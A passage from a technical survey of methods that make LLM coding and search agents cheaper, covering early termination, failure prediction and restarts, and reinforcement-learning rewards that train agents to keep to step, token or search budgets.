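A harness can also give the agent records of earlier runs to compare its progress with. Guo, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *EET* (experience-driven early termination), built a store of records from up to 207 coding tasks outside their test set, keeping only successful runs. Each record contains a short description of the problem, the main steps of the repair and an assessment of how reliable it was.

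For a new task, the harness adds the most similar record to the prompt if it is similar enough. After each edit or test run, the agent rates from 0 to 100 how confident it is that its changes solve the problem, and it stops if the rating exceeds 90. Some agents write several complete patches and choose among them. For these, the model also rates each finished patch, and the agent writes no more patches if the rating is above 90 or below 40.

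Guo and colleagues compared EET with Gao and Peng's extension strategy, which they ran with a turn limit at the 25th percentile and one extension to the 50th. The table shows changes from the unmodified agents on SWE-bench Verified, with changes in solve rate given in percentage points. Agentless follows a fixed sequence of operations, so the turn limit doesn't apply to it.

| Agent and model | EET: cost / solve rate | Turn limit: cost / solve rate |
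|---|---|---|
| Agentless, GPT-5-mini | −55.1% / +7.8 | n/a |
| Agentless, DeepSeek-V3.2 | −32.2% / +7.2 | n/a |
| Mini-SWE-Agent, GPT-5-mini | −19.4% / +1.0 | −50.5% / −13.0 |
| Mini-SWE-Agent, DeepSeek-V3.2 | −19.3% / +0.6 | −41.6% / −11.0 |
| Trae Agent, GPT-5-mini | −28.2% / 0.0 | −34.6% / −10.0 |
| Trae Agent, DeepSeek-V3.2 | −36.7% / −0.2 | −38.7% / −8.8 |

The paper's main figure for EET, a 32% saving, includes Agentless. In the four configurations where both EET and the turn limit apply, EET saved 26% on average and left the solve rate almost unchanged, while the turn limit saved 41% but lowered the solve rate by 10.7 points.

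EET looks clearly better for Trae Agent, where it saved nearly as much money as the turn limit without the loss. The choice is less clear for Mini-SWE-Agent, because the turn limit saved more than twice as much as EET. The comparison also uses Gao and Peng's tightest pair of limits, under which their agents had already lost 5 to 11 points compared with no limit. A looser limit with savings closer to EET's would have made a fairer comparison.

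When Guo and colleagues removed the records but kept the stopping rule, Trae Agent with GPT-5-mini had a solve rate 10.4 points lower than the unmodified agent's. With the records but no stopping rule, it solved about as many tasks as the unmodified agent and cost 3% more. The savings therefore came from stopping, and the records kept the agent from stopping at the wrong time.

The reported savings exclude the cost of creating the records. In three of the six configurations, creating them cost more than EET saved across all 500 test tasks. For Mini-SWE-Agent with GPT-5-mini, for example, the records cost $7.10 to create and saved $3.11. A developer would recover the cost only by continuing to use the records on more tasks.

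EET mostly predicts success. While writing a patch, the agent can stop only if it judges that it has finished. The rule for hopeless cases applies after the patch is complete. By then the ratings are informative, since only 9% to 14% of patches rated below 40 passed the tests. Predicting failure while the agent is still exploring is harder.

### When a failed run is lost

*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measures how an agent's chance of success changes during a run. It defines the value of a prefix, V(hₜ), as the probability that the agent succeeds if it continues from its history after step t with the steps it has left. To estimate this value, the researchers restored the files and conversation as they were after that step, let the agent continue many times, and tested the results. If 9 of 32 continuations succeed, the estimated value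 is about 0.28. The decisive step is the one with the largest drop in value.

A coding agent based on Qwen3.6-27B attempted each of 150 SWE-bench Verified tasks eight times, with a cap of 100 steps. The analysis covered 47 failed runs from tasks the agent had solved in two to six of its eight attempts, since failure on those tasks wasn't inevitable. It used an average of 331 continuations per run.

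The decisive step came a median of 28% of the way through the run. In 35 of the 47 runs, it came at or before the agent's first edit. The agent read or searched code in 81% of decisive steps, only slightly higher than the 75% for all steps.

In one run, the agent had to fix the spacing of nested figures in the plotting library Matplotlib. After step 5, when it had read the relevant class, 9 of 32 continuations succeeded. At step 6, it wrongly decided that the fault was in a different class and searched for it, and none of 32 continuations from that point succeeded. The search itself did no damage, but the agent kept to its wrong explanation for another 51 steps.

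In most of the failed runs (30 of 47), the agent's chances declined over many steps, and no single step accounted for half of the loss. In simulations, the method identified the exact decisive step only 28% of the time and came within three steps 47% of the time, so the median is approximate. A second agent, built on a smaller model, gave a similar figure of 27% over 60 failed runs.

### The effect of a shrinking budget

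The value of a prefix, V, can also fall when the agent has done nothing wrong. An agent that finds the right explanation at step 90 and needs 15 more steps will fail under a cap of 100, although it would succeed under a higher one. A drop in V can therefore come from damage to the work, the loss of remaining steps, or both.

To separate the two, Shen and colleagues took ten runs and gave the continuations the full 100 steps again. The decisive step moved later in four runs, including two where it moved to the last step, and never moved earlier. The normal procedure can therefore make a run look lost sooner than it was.

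This doesn't seem to explain the early median. Among the 29 runs where the agent submitted a patch before the cap, only 6% of continuations ran out of steps, and the median decisive step was at 24%, based on the study's per-run figures. For the 18 runs that hit the cap, 62% of continuations ran out of steps and the median was 44%. The two causes are harder to separate for the smaller model, because 58% of all its continuations ran out of steps and the decisive step came later with the full budget in all ten control runs.

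A controller that cannot exceed the cap can use V unchanged, because its decisions depend on whether the agent can finish in the remaining steps. But if the harness can grant an extension, a low V might mean only that the agent needs more steps.

### Why early loss is hard to detect

If most failed runs are lost in their first third, a monitor that stopped them early could in principle save most of their steps. But Shen and colleagues found the decisive steps by rerunning the agent hundreds of times and testing the results. A monitor has only one run to work from, and the decisive step in it may be an ordinary file search.

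Shen and colleagues asked four OpenAI models to read failed runs and mark the first mistake in each. Even with the whole run to read, only 7 of 188 answers named the decisive step. Two of the models also reported a mistake in eight of ten successful runs.

In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether success or failure could be predicted early in 147,002 recorded coding runs. They measured how often a predictor scored a successful run higher than a failed one, so guessing would achieve 50%. In the main set of runs, a predictor based on the issue and the agent's actions reached 61% after 20,000 tokens when the two runs could come from any tasks, but it did no better than chance when both came from the same task. Neither did a fine-tuned language model, although 88% of the runs had already executed tests by that point.

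The 61% therefore mostly reflects how hard the tasks were. The predictor could identify tasks on which the agent usually fails, but it couldn't tell a good attempt from a bad one. A predictor given only the agent's success rate on each task scored 97% across tasks and 50% within them. Results like Liang and colleagues' may also partly reflect task difficulty, since that study recorded one run per agent on each task. A harness meant only to avoid hard tasks could try to screen them out before the agent starts.

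Comparisons within a task improved slightly, to 54% after 40,000 tokens and 56% after 60,000. By then only 23% of runs were still going, and little budget remained for another attempt.

The distinction matters most when a harness might restart a failing run. Shen and colleagues restarted 30 runs at points where their measurements favoured restarting. They made eight fresh attempts per run, using only the steps that remained. These attempts succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% for continuing. The advantage disappeared when they chose the restart points using ordinary predictions. Srinivasan and colleagues simulated 224 settings, and in 216 of them continuing the run solved more tasks at a lower average cost than restarting it.

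Those restarts discarded everything the agent had done. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made the stopped attempt's edits available to the new one. With a small failure monitor and Qwen3.6-27B as the agent, this raised the solve rate from 66.6% to 71.8%, while restarting from scratch reached 66.8%. Less work is lost to a mistaken stop when the edits are kept, so a harness can act on a less reliable forecast.

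## Training an agent to keep to a stated budget

Monitors, forecasts and restarts leave the agent itself unchanged. A developer who can train the model can also reward runs that succeed within a stated limit, so that the agent learns to adapt to whatever limit the prompt contains.

### How reinforcement learning works

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour in the high-scoring ones more likely. One common version has the model attempt the same task several times. If attempt i out of G scores Rᵢ, its training signal is that score minus the group's average:

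Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (R₁ + … + R_G)/G.

Suppose the model attempts a task eight times, succeeding three times and failing five, and each success scores 1 and each failure 0. Subtracting the average score, 0.375, gives each success a signal of +0.625 and each failure −0.375. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the text it wrote in the successful attempts slightly more likely and the text in the failed attempts slightly less likely. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every signal is zero and the model learns nothing from that task.

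The training signal applies to everything the model wrote in a run. If a successful run included four pointless searches, it makes those searches more likely along with the useful steps.

The original form of this method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), also divides each signal by the spread of the group's scores and averages the training update over the length of the run. The averaging gives each word of a long failed run a weaker correction than each word of a short one, which can encourage failed runs to grow longer. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues at Apple and the University of Oxford leave out both the division and the averaging in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), the most detailed comparison of rewards for keeping to a budget.

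### Why rewarding success alone isn't enough

Suppose the prompt gives a limit of 10 steps, and one attempt solves the task in 8 steps while another takes 30. If only success counts, both score 1, and they would do so whatever the stated limit. Training therefore gives the model no incentive to follow the limit.

Lamb and colleagues trained one agent this way for comparison. It could see its total and remaining budget on every turn but used roughly the same amount whatever the limit.

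Training on success alone can make an agent worse under a tight limit. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* includes an experiment in which the agent submits a program, sees which tests it fails and revises it, for up to ten turns. Training raised the share of tasks that a small model solved in at least one of eight attempts from 48.3% to 59.0% when the model had all ten turns, but lowered that share from 34.0% to 29.2% when it had a quarter of them.

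The same study compared the next program each model wrote from identical points in a run. The trained model did better than the untrained one in only 46.8% of these cases. When the researchers first put an error into the program, the trained model did better in 67.3%. Training seems to have improved recovery from mistakes more than it improved the first attempt. This fits the reward, which gives a run with a repaired mistake the same score as a run with no mistakes. However, repairs use up turns, and an agent under a tight limit may not have enough left to make them.

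### The remaining budget as part of the state

In reinforcement learning, the state is the information that determines what can happen next. For an agent with a limit, this includes the remaining budget. *Racing the Clock* (2026), which studies agents that search several rooms for objects of a given type, explains why. Even if the rooms look the same, an agent with few actions left may do best to go for an object it expects to find nearby, while one with many left can explore first and find more later.

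Lamb and colleagues therefore add the remaining budget, b, to the state and update it after each action a:

b(t+1) = b(t) − κ(a(t)).

Here κ is the amount of the budget that the action uses. Under a step budget, κ is 1 for every turn. Under an API-call budget, it is the number of calls the agent's code makes to other programs. Under a token budget, it is the number of tokens the model writes, including its reasoning. If an agent has a budget of 15 API calls and makes three on its first turn and two on its second, it has 12 left after the first turn and 10 after the second.

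The harness writes the remaining and total budget into the conversation after every turn. If the agent goes over budget, the message shows zero remaining and the size of the overrun. The token budget doesn't count text the agent reads, so keeping to it wouldn't limit how much text the agent rereads as the conversation grows.

The opening prompt also gives advice that depends on the budget's unit. With a step budget, it recommends putting several independent API calls into one step. This saves nothing with an API-call budget, so the prompt instead warns the agent not to look up the same thing twice. With a token budget, the agent has to begin each step by stating how many tokens it plans to use.

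Like the Budget Tracker, this prompt combines a count with advice. But every agent in this study received both, including the untrained one, so the differences between them can't be due to the prompt. The study doesn't show how well training would work without the advice.

### The agents and their tasks

Lamb and colleagues trained the 4- and 9-billion-parameter versions of the open model Qwen3.5. Most of the tests used AppWorld, a set of simulated apps, including versions of Spotify and Venmo, in which the agent carries out requests by writing Python code. Each block of code is one step and can make several API calls. The other environment was BabyAI, a grid of rooms in which the agent follows instructions by moving around and handling objects. The agent can make several moves in one turn.

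The researchers trained a separate agent for each combination of model size, environment and unit. AppWorld had three units and BabyAI had one, which makes eight experiments for each reward. An agent that learned to manage steps didn't also learn to manage tokens, and no agent had to manage two units at once.

Within each experiment, however, a single agent had to handle many different limits. In AppWorld, the larger model trained with step limits of 10, 15, 18, 22, 25 and 29. Lamb and colleagues chose these to span the 1st to the 90th percentile of the number of steps used by the agent trained on success alone. That agent almost never finished within 10 steps, so an agent had to work differently to meet the lowest limit.

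The agents were tested on two measures. Success within budget is the share of runs that solve the task without exceeding the limit. Natural compliance is the share of runs that end within the limit when the harness doesn't enforce it, whether or not they solve the task. An agent that always gives up on its first step would have perfect natural compliance but solve no tasks.

The untrained 9-billion-parameter model solved 37% of the AppWorld tasks within a limit of 36 steps, and the smaller untrained model solved 19%. Under token limits, the larger untrained model stayed within its budget in fewer than half of its runs.

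### Ways to penalise overspending

The study compared ten rewards that depend on the budget. The simplest, Gate, gives 1 for a success within the limit and 0 for everything else. Gate-Neg also subtracts 1 from any run that exceeds the limit, even a successful one. Lamb and colleagues took this rule from the training of the model Kimi K3.

Other rewards increase the penalty with the size of the overrun. Let c be the amount spent divided by the limit, so that a run of 12 steps with a limit of 10 has c = 1.2. Linear-Mag pays

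R − 0.5 · min(c − 1, 1)

for a run that overspends, where R is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The penalty starts at zero and reaches its maximum of 0.5 at twice the limit. Sigmoid-Gate uses a curve that starts out twice as steep and approaches a maximum penalty of 1.

Dual adds a learned price to Linear-Mag. Each training limit has its own price, which a run pays in full if it overspends at all. The price starts at zero and rises when more than 5% of the runs at that limit overspend. For the larger model, it changes after each training update by

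0.06 · (p − 0.05),

where p is the share of the latest runs at that limit that overspent. If 65% of them overspend, the price rises by 0.036, and at that rate it would reach its maximum of 0.5 after 14 updates. If none overspend, it falls by 0.003. Because the prices are separate, an agent can't make up for overspending at a limit of 10 by complying at 29.

Suppose an agent makes four attempts at a task with a limit of 10 steps. It solves the task twice, in 8 steps and in 12, and fails twice, also after 8 and 12 steps. The table shows each attempt's score under each reward, with the training signal in brackets.

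| Reward | Solved in 8 | Solved in 12 | Failed after 8 | Failed after 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success alone | 1 (+0.50) | 1 (+0.50) | 0 (−0.50) | 0 (−0.50) |
| Gate | 1 (+0.75) | 0 (−0.25) | 0 (−0.25) | 0 (−0.25) |
| Gate-Neg | 1 (+1.25) | −1 (−0.75) | 0 (+0.25) | −1 (−0.75) |
| Linear-Mag | 1 (+0.55) | 0.9 (+0.45) | 0 (−0.45) | −0.1 (−0.55) |
| Sigmoid-Gate | 1 (+0.60) | 0.8 (+0.40) | 0 (−0.40) | −0.2 (−0.60) |
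| Dual, at its highest price | 1 (+0.80) | 0.4 (+0.20) | 0 (−0.20) | −0.6 (−0.80) |

Under Gate, a late success gets the same reward as a failure. Gate-Neg makes the agent more likely to repeat the failure that stayed within the limit, because that failure's reward of 0 is above the group's average of −0.25. An agent trained this way may learn that giving up is safer than risking an overrun. Under Dual, the two penalties together can't exceed 1, so a late success never gets a lower reward than a failure within the limit.

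Linear-Mag barely distinguishes the two successes. If the agent solved the task on all four attempts, twice in 8 steps and twice in 12, its signals would be only +0.05 and −0.05, compared with +0.5 and −0.5 under Gate. Standard GRPO would enlarge these small signals by dividing them by the spread of the scores, but Lamb and colleagues left that division out. Linear-Mag might therefore do better in a training program that keeps the division.

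A penalty that grows with the overrun is useful when every attempt goes over the limit. Suppose four attempts all fail, after 12, 14, 16 and 20 steps. Gate and Gate-Neg give all four the same reward, so the agent learns nothing. One part of Dual's penalty is also the same for every run and cancels out. The other part is 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, which gives the shortest run a signal of +0.175 and the longest −0.225. The agent can then learn to reduce its overrun even before it can finish within the limit.

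### Which rewards worked best

Lamb and colleagues ranked the ten rewards by success within budget. At each limit, they measured how many percentage points each of the others was behind the best reward. They call the average gap the regret. The table covers eight of the ten rewards.

| Reward | Regret | Within 2 points of the best | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual | 2.92 | 38.8% | 10.8% |
| Gate | 3.33 | 39.8% | 12.4% |
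| Linear-Cost | 3.75 | 39.3% | 11.6% |
| Sigmoid-Gate | 3.82 | 36.9% | 20.1% |
| Gate-Neg | 6.00 | 26.0% | 16.1% |
| Rate | 7.46 | 26.0% | 3.1% |
| Trunc | 7.56 | 20.5% | 6.6% |
| Linear-Mag | 14.01 | 6.5% | 3.1% |

Dual had the smallest average gap, and Sigmoid-Gate was the best choice at more limits than any other reward. But the top four are within one point of each other, and most comparisons rest on one training run per reward and setting. To see how much results vary between training runs, the researchers repeated training with Linear-Mag and Sigmoid-Gate for one setting. The three Linear-Mag agents differed by around ten points at intermediate limits, and the three Sigmoid-Gate agents by a few points. Testing also adds some noise. Each AppWorld result comes from 672 runs, so a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about two points even if all the runs are independent.

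This evidence isn't enough to rank the top four. It suggests that Linear-Mag is a poor choice in this training setup, since Sigmoid-Gate generally stayed ahead of it at tight and intermediate limits when the researchers repeated the training. It also suggests that a developer loses little by starting with Gate, which is the easiest to implement and has no penalty to tune.

Two of the weakest rewards resemble the two parts of Dual. Linear-Mag, which penalizes only the size of the overrun, had a regret of 14.01. Rate, which applies only a learned penalty with a maximum of 1 instead of 0.5, had a regret of 7.46. Dual combines both parts and had a regret of 2.92, which fits the example in which each part helps where the other gives no signal.

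Linear-Cost penalizes the agent for using its budget even before it reaches the limit. It subtracts c/2 from the score, up to a maximum of 1, and Lamb and colleagues trace it to the penalty on reasoning length in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). They conclude that an early penalty doesn't necessarily improve success within budget, since Dual and Gate did slightly better without one. However, Linear-Cost and Linear-Mag increase their penalties at the same rate between the limit and twice the limit. They differ only in that Linear-Cost also penalizes use before the limit, and its regret was about ten points lower. An early penalty may therefore help when the penalty for exceeding the limit is weak.

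Gate-Neg generally had the highest natural compliance, as expected from its large penalty, but it succeeded less often. Which reward is better depends on whether the harness can enforce the limit. If it can, the agent will be stopped at the limit anyway, and the developer should choose the reward with the most success within budget. If nothing outside the agent will stop it, Gate-Neg's higher compliance may justify its lower success rate.

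No reward produced perfect compliance in every setting. Even Dual, which raises its penalty whenever more than 5% of runs exceed the budget, can't guarantee that overruns stay within 5%, because the penalty has a maximum. Lamb and colleagues advise keeping a hard cap wherever the limit is strict. When agents trained with Gate or Gate-Neg did exceed the budget, they usually did so by comparatively little, even though neither reward penalizes larger overruns more heavily.

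### Stopping training runs at the limit

The Trunc reward stops each training run at the limit and scores what the agent has achieved by then. In the four-attempt example, it gives rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, as Gate does, but Gate lets the two longer runs continue to step 12 before giving them 0. Gate produced a regret of 3.33, less than half of Trunc's 7.56.

The extra steps under Gate give the model more to learn from. Steps 11 and 12 have a signal of −0.25, so training discourages the agent from continuing after its budget runs out. Under Trunc, those steps never happen because the harness stops any training run that reaches the limit, so the agent never has to learn to stop by itself.

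That explains the improvement in natural compliance more easily than the increase in successes within the limit, since nothing an agent does at step 11 can affect whether it finished by step 10. But discouraging another round of checking at step 11 may also make the agent less likely to do it at step 9. Long training runs may also show the agent how to solve a task it can't yet solve within the limit. This applies to rewards such as Sigmoid-Gate, but not to Gate, which never rewards a late success.

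Trunc takes less computation to train with. Under a limit of 10 steps, the harness stops a run after 10, while the larger model's AppWorld runs under Gate could continue for up to 40. Lamb and colleagues gave both methods the same number of training updates, not the same amount of computation. When they extended the repeated runs of Sigmoid-Gate and Linear-Mag from 120 updates to 200, success improved at many limits. Trunc might close some of the gap if a developer used the saved computation for more updates.

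Stopping runs at the limit can also work well if the limit varies. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* proposes BudgetMix, which picks a turn limit for each group of attempts from ten equally spaced values up to the full allowance. The prompt states the limit and the turns left, and a run that reaches the limit without success scores zero. Compared with training at the full allowance only, BudgetMix raised success by an average of 7.5 points with a quarter of the turns, 5.3 with half, 4.0 with three quarters and about one with all of them. These averages cover four kinds of task, two model sizes and three training methods.

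In the programming test described earlier, the small model trained with BudgetMix solved 38.1% of the tasks with a quarter of the turns, more than the untrained model's 34.0%.

BudgetMix follows nearly the same rule as Trunc, but the two studies compare that rule with different alternatives. One study finds that training with varied, enforced limits is better than training with a single generous limit. The other finds that letting the agent run past the varied limits without reward may be better still. A developer with little computing power could reasonably start with enforced limits.

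### What the agents learned to do

The agents trained to respect a budget generally used more steps or tokens when the limit was higher and when the task was harder. The limit's effect was clearest on hard tasks. The number of API calls rose sharply with difficulty but changed little with the limit. An agent can combine several calls into one step, but it may be unable to get information from six places with three calls.

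Combining API calls into a single step was one of the main ways the larger model worked within a tight step limit in AppWorld. Agents trained with Gate, Sigmoid-Gate or Dual made about 1.9 calls per step when they had 10 steps, and between 1.5 and 1.6 when they had 32. The agent trained on success alone made about one call per step at every limit, although its prompt also recommended combining them. At a limit of 15 it averaged 1.03, while the untrained model averaged 1.45. Training on success alone seems to have removed the model's habit of combining calls, which would have saved steps.

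These averages include only runs that ended within the limit, which may exaggerate the adaptation. Even if an agent behaved the same way under every limit, only the runs that happened to combine many calls would finish within a limit of 10, so the average would be higher than with a limit of 32. This can't explain the difference between the rewards at the same limit, but it may explain part of the rise from about 1.5 to 1.9.

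The agents fit more calls into each step, so a developer who pays for each call would have to train with a call budget instead.

BabyAI shows the risk of combining actions in one turn. In one run with a limit of seven turns, the agent planned a route through two doors, sent seven moves in a single turn, and finished in four turns. But the agent sees nothing between moves sent in the same turn, so if a door isn't where it expects, the remaining moves go wrong. A single unrecognised command also cancels the whole sequence and still uses up a turn.

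When Lamb and colleagues counted successes regardless of the limit, runs that used more steps generally solved more tasks. An agent that keeps to a low limit therefore fails some tasks it could have solved with a higher one, even though it uses its steps better.

### New limits and new tasks

The agents could handle limits they had not trained on. Lamb and colleagues tested the larger model in AppWorld with step limits from 4 to 36, after training it on only six values from 10 to 29. The versions trained with the better rewards still outperformed the untrained model and the one trained on success alone. The same was generally true on 417 harder AppWorld tasks, which included apps the agents had never used. On these tasks, the larger model's rate of success within budget kept rising as the limit increased past 29.

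The researchers also tested the agents trained on AppWorld steps, without further training, on ASTRA, a benchmark of personal-assistant tasks involving email, calendars, messages and contacts. They used 3,116 scenarios with limits from 2 to 14 steps. Agents trained with the better rewards again generally succeeded within the limit more often and had higher natural compliance.

ASTRA normally uses a different format for tool calls, but Lamb and colleagues gave it the same Python interface and nearly the same instructions as AppWorld, so the agents faced new tasks with a familiar interface and definition of a step. The test doesn't show whether an agent trained this way would stay within a limit in an unfamiliar harness, or whether models much larger than 9 billion parameters would need the training.

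### Training without a permanent counter

All these agents saw their remaining budget on every turn. In *One Policy, Any Budget*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a search agent could learn to manage when told only its total budget. Their method, AnySearch, trains an agent in two phases, with limits of one to five searches per question.

In the first phase, a fifth of the training, the harness shows the number of searches used and remaining on every turn. It also prompts the agent to consider whether it has enough information and whether another search is worthwhile. The limit starts at five and falls in stages to one, so the agent learns to search before it learns to use fewer searches. In the second phase, the harness shows only the total, at the start. It picks a new limit for each question, favouring those at which the agent has been least accurate. The reward includes a bonus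 for unused searches when the answer is correct.

With a limit of five searches, an AnySearch agent built on the small model Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered an average of 43.1% of questions across seven question sets. The best of the other trained search agents, StepSearch, reached 40.3%. AnySearch also worked at limits above its training range. On Bamboogle, a set of 125 questions that require several facts, its accuracy rose from about 40% with five searches to about 42% with eight, a gain of only two or three correct answers.

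When Sun and colleagues kept the counter throughout training and removed it only for the test, accuracy fell noticeably, especially at low limits, because the agent had come to depend on it. After the two-phase training, in which the counter was removed during training, putting it back for the test brought no further benefit.

This doesn't conflict with the argument for including the remaining budget in the state, because an agent that knows its total can work out how much is left. The untrained models that Wu, Das and colleagues tested failed to do this over hundreds of priced searches, but counting to eight is much easier. An agent with a token budget probably still needs the harness to keep count.

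## Rewarding fewer calls: a price instead of a limit

Training an agent only to stay within a limit doesn't reward it for making fewer calls than the limit allows. To encourage fewer calls, a developer can subtract a penalty from the training reward for each one. The bonus for unused searches in AnySearch, the method of Sun and colleagues described above, acts as such a penalty because each search reduces the bonus.

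Under a limit of ten calls, the tenth call is free and the harness forbids the eleventh. Under a price, the agent may make any number of calls, but each one has to raise its chance of success by more than it costs. If n is the number of calls, training with a limit B maximises the probability of success subject to n ≤ B. Training with a price λ per call maximises

P(success) − λ · E[n].

### One last check

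Suppose an agent has an answer that is right with probability 0.80, and one more call to check it would raise this to 0.84. If a correct answer scores 1, the check adds 0.04 to the expected score. If each call deducts 0.05, checking lowers the expected score to 0.79, so the agent should answer immediately. If each call deducts 0.03, checking raises the expected score to 0.81. With only a limit that the agent hasn't reached, checking deducts nothing, so the agent should check.

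A price per call doesn't cap the total number of calls. If each of 12 calls adds 0.06 to the chance of success and the price is 0.05 per call, the agent should make all 12. A developer who wants a guaranteed maximum needs a limit, but can use a price as well.

To match a developer's interests, the price of a call should be its cost divided by the value of a success. Sun and colleagues put the cost of a web search at half a cent, based on Google's charges. A price of 0.05 would then suit an answer worth ten cents. If the answer is worth $10, the price should be 0.0005, and even a search that raises the chance of success by a tenth of a percentage point is worth more than it costs.

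### Why a uniform price hurts hard tasks most

Suppose an easy question needs one search, which raises the chance of success from 0.30 to 0.90. A hard question needs eight, which together raise it from 0.05 to 0.40, and fewer than eight add nothing. At a price of 0.05 per search, the agent gains 0.60 on the easy question and loses 0.05. On the hard question, it would gain 0.35 and lose 0.40, so it scores higher by guessing. Guessing is the right choice if the price reflects what searches actually cost. But if the developer picked the price only to shorten runs, the agent learns to give up on questions that were worth the searches.

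Penalizing each call can teach an agent to give up early on hard questions, and training that compares each attempt with its group's average can make this worse. Suppose four attempts at a hard question all fail, after 2, 4, 6 and 8 calls. If success is the only reward, they all score the same and the agent learns nothing. With a penalty of 0.05 per call, they score −0.10, −0.20, −0.30 and −0.40. The average is −0.25, so the shortest attempt gets a training signal of +0.15 and the longest gets −0.15. The agent learns to fail sooner and becomes less likely to make the eight calls that would sometimes have succeeded.

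Experiments with prompts point to the same risk. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* found that when instructions discouraged tool use, agents lost substantially more accuracy per saved call on hard tasks than on easy ones.

### OTC-PO: multiplying instead of adding

In *Acting Less is Reasoning More!*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025) introduced Optimal Tool Call-controlled Policy Optimization (OTC-PO), an early attempt to avoid rewarding quick failures. When they added a score for making few calls to the score for a correct answer, the model raised its reward by making fewer calls without answering correctly. They therefore multiplied the two scores, so a wrong answer gets no reward, however few calls the model makes.

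If the model makes m calls, and n is the smallest number with which any attempt so far has answered that question correctly, a correct answer earns

sin(π · m/(m + n)).

This equals 1 when m = n, 0.87 when the model makes twice as many calls as necessary, and 0.71 when it makes three times as many. A separate formula covers questions that the model has answered without any calls.

With Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, OTC-PO cut searches per question from Search-R1's 3.28 to 1.04, while accuracy went from 44.9% to 44.6%. Search-R1 was rewarded only for success and could search at most four times, so it used most of the searches it was allowed on questions that usually needed one. Wang and colleagues also changed the prompt to ask for searches only when necessary, which may account for some of the reduction.

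The results for a 3-billion-parameter model were less consistent. Accuracy fell from 40.3% to 35.5% with one training algorithm and rose from 40.4% to 44.4% with another. *AdaTIR* (2026), whose method takes a task's difficulty into account, found that OTC-PO reduced the accuracy of an even smaller model that solved mathematics problems with code. AdaTIR's own model gained 6.6 points on one competition while making 44.4% fewer calls, but that gain is only two of the competition's 30 problems.

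OTC-PO's estimate of the necessary calls can also fall because of luck. If one attempt guesses the answer without searching, n becomes zero. In the search experiments, a correct answer then earns 0.87 after one search and 0.71 after two, even if the model could rarely repeat the guess.

### AnySearch: a bonus that fades on hard questions

AnySearch also pays its bonus only for correct answers. A correct answer scores 0.5, and smaller terms cover format and length. For a correct answer that uses s of B permitted searches, the bonus is

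γ · (B − s)/B · (1 − (s − s_min)/(s_max − s_min)),

where s_min and s_max are the fewest and most searches among the correct attempts at the same question. The first fraction rewards unused searches, and the last factor compares the attempt with the other correct ones. The weight γ is 0.3 times the share of attempts that were correct, so it fades when the agent rarely answers a question correctly.

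Suppose the limit is five searches and four of five attempts succeed, after 1, 2, 3 and 3 searches. The weight is 0.24, and the bonuses are about 0.19, 0.07, 0 and 0. If only one attempt succeeds, after three searches, the weight is 0.06 and the bonus is 0.024, so almost all of the training signal comes from correctness. If all five attempts succeed, they are equally correct, and the bonus trains the agent to prefer the ones with fewer searches.

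Sun and colleagues tested the bonus with Qwen3-4B on 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions require facts from two places. The average search counts in this table are calculated from their figures for accuracy and correct answers per search.

| Weight on the bonus | Correct answers | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8% | 1.54 |
| Fixed at half the maximum | 36.6% | 1.10 |
| Fixed at the maximum | 35.4% | 1.08 |
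| Fading on hard questions | 37.5% | 1.10 |

The fixed maximum saved almost no more searches than the fading weight and was about two points less accurate. The agent without any bonus used the most searches and was the least accurate, so saving searches did not reduce accuracy here. On the same questions, the agent with the fading bonus correctly answered 417 that the agent without it got wrong, and missed 77 that the other got right. It had stopped with searches left in only 41 of those 77 cases.

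Because accuracy kept rising slightly at limits above the training range, Sun and colleagues conclude that the agent searches in proportion to its budget. Their example is a question about when the French arrived in the region around Philipsburg, in the Caribbean. With a limit of six, the AnySearch agent made four searches and found the right date, while Search-R1 stopped after two and gave the date the Dutch founded the town.

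That example is unusual. On HotpotQA, the Qwen2.5-7B agent averaged about 1.27 searches with a limit of four, 1.17 with five and 1.12 with six. The averages for all three models on four question sets lie between 1.06 and 1.27, and most fall slightly as the limit rises. The agents may be shifting searches from easy questions to hard ones, which an average wouldn't reveal, but there is no sign here that they use more of a larger budget. Search-R1, which was trained without varying limits, went from 1.51 to 1.77 searches over the same range, and its accuracy rose almost as much as the AnySearch agent's. Within this range, the AnySearch agent seems to respond more to the reward for searching less than to the number of searches allowed.

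Sun and colleagues also ran BATS, the planning and verification system described earlier, on the same small models. With Qwen2.5-7B and five searches, it averaged 22.7%, about half of AnySearch's 43.1%. This doesn't refute the gains BATS showed with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. BATS relies on the model's existing ability to plan and check its own answers, and the small models received no training for it, whereas AnySearch and most of the other methods compared used models trained to search. The original BATS tests also allowed up to 100 searches and 100 page visits, enough for several full attempts, and five searches leave little room for that. But BATS also scored lower than Search-o1, another method without extra training, on all three small models, so it seems a poor choice for a small model with very few searches.

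### CARE-PO: a price that depends on the task

In *CARE-PO*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) adjust the penalty for calls to how many a task should need. They first examined 221 runs on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that can require web searches, files and code. A judge model found at least one removable call in 82.8% of the runs. The most common waste was a call that returned nothing new. Runs that repeated earlier calls or ignored a useful clue were less common but failed more often.

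Before training, a judge model reduces a successful recorded run of each task to its essential steps. The number of these steps is the task's reference budget, and the facts they uncover form a checklist of evidence. A second prompt checks the estimate. This budget stays fixed, unlike the comparison in OTC-PO, so one lucky guess can't increase the penalty for later calls.

A successful run scores

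1 + 0.5 · tanh(g · (1 − u)),

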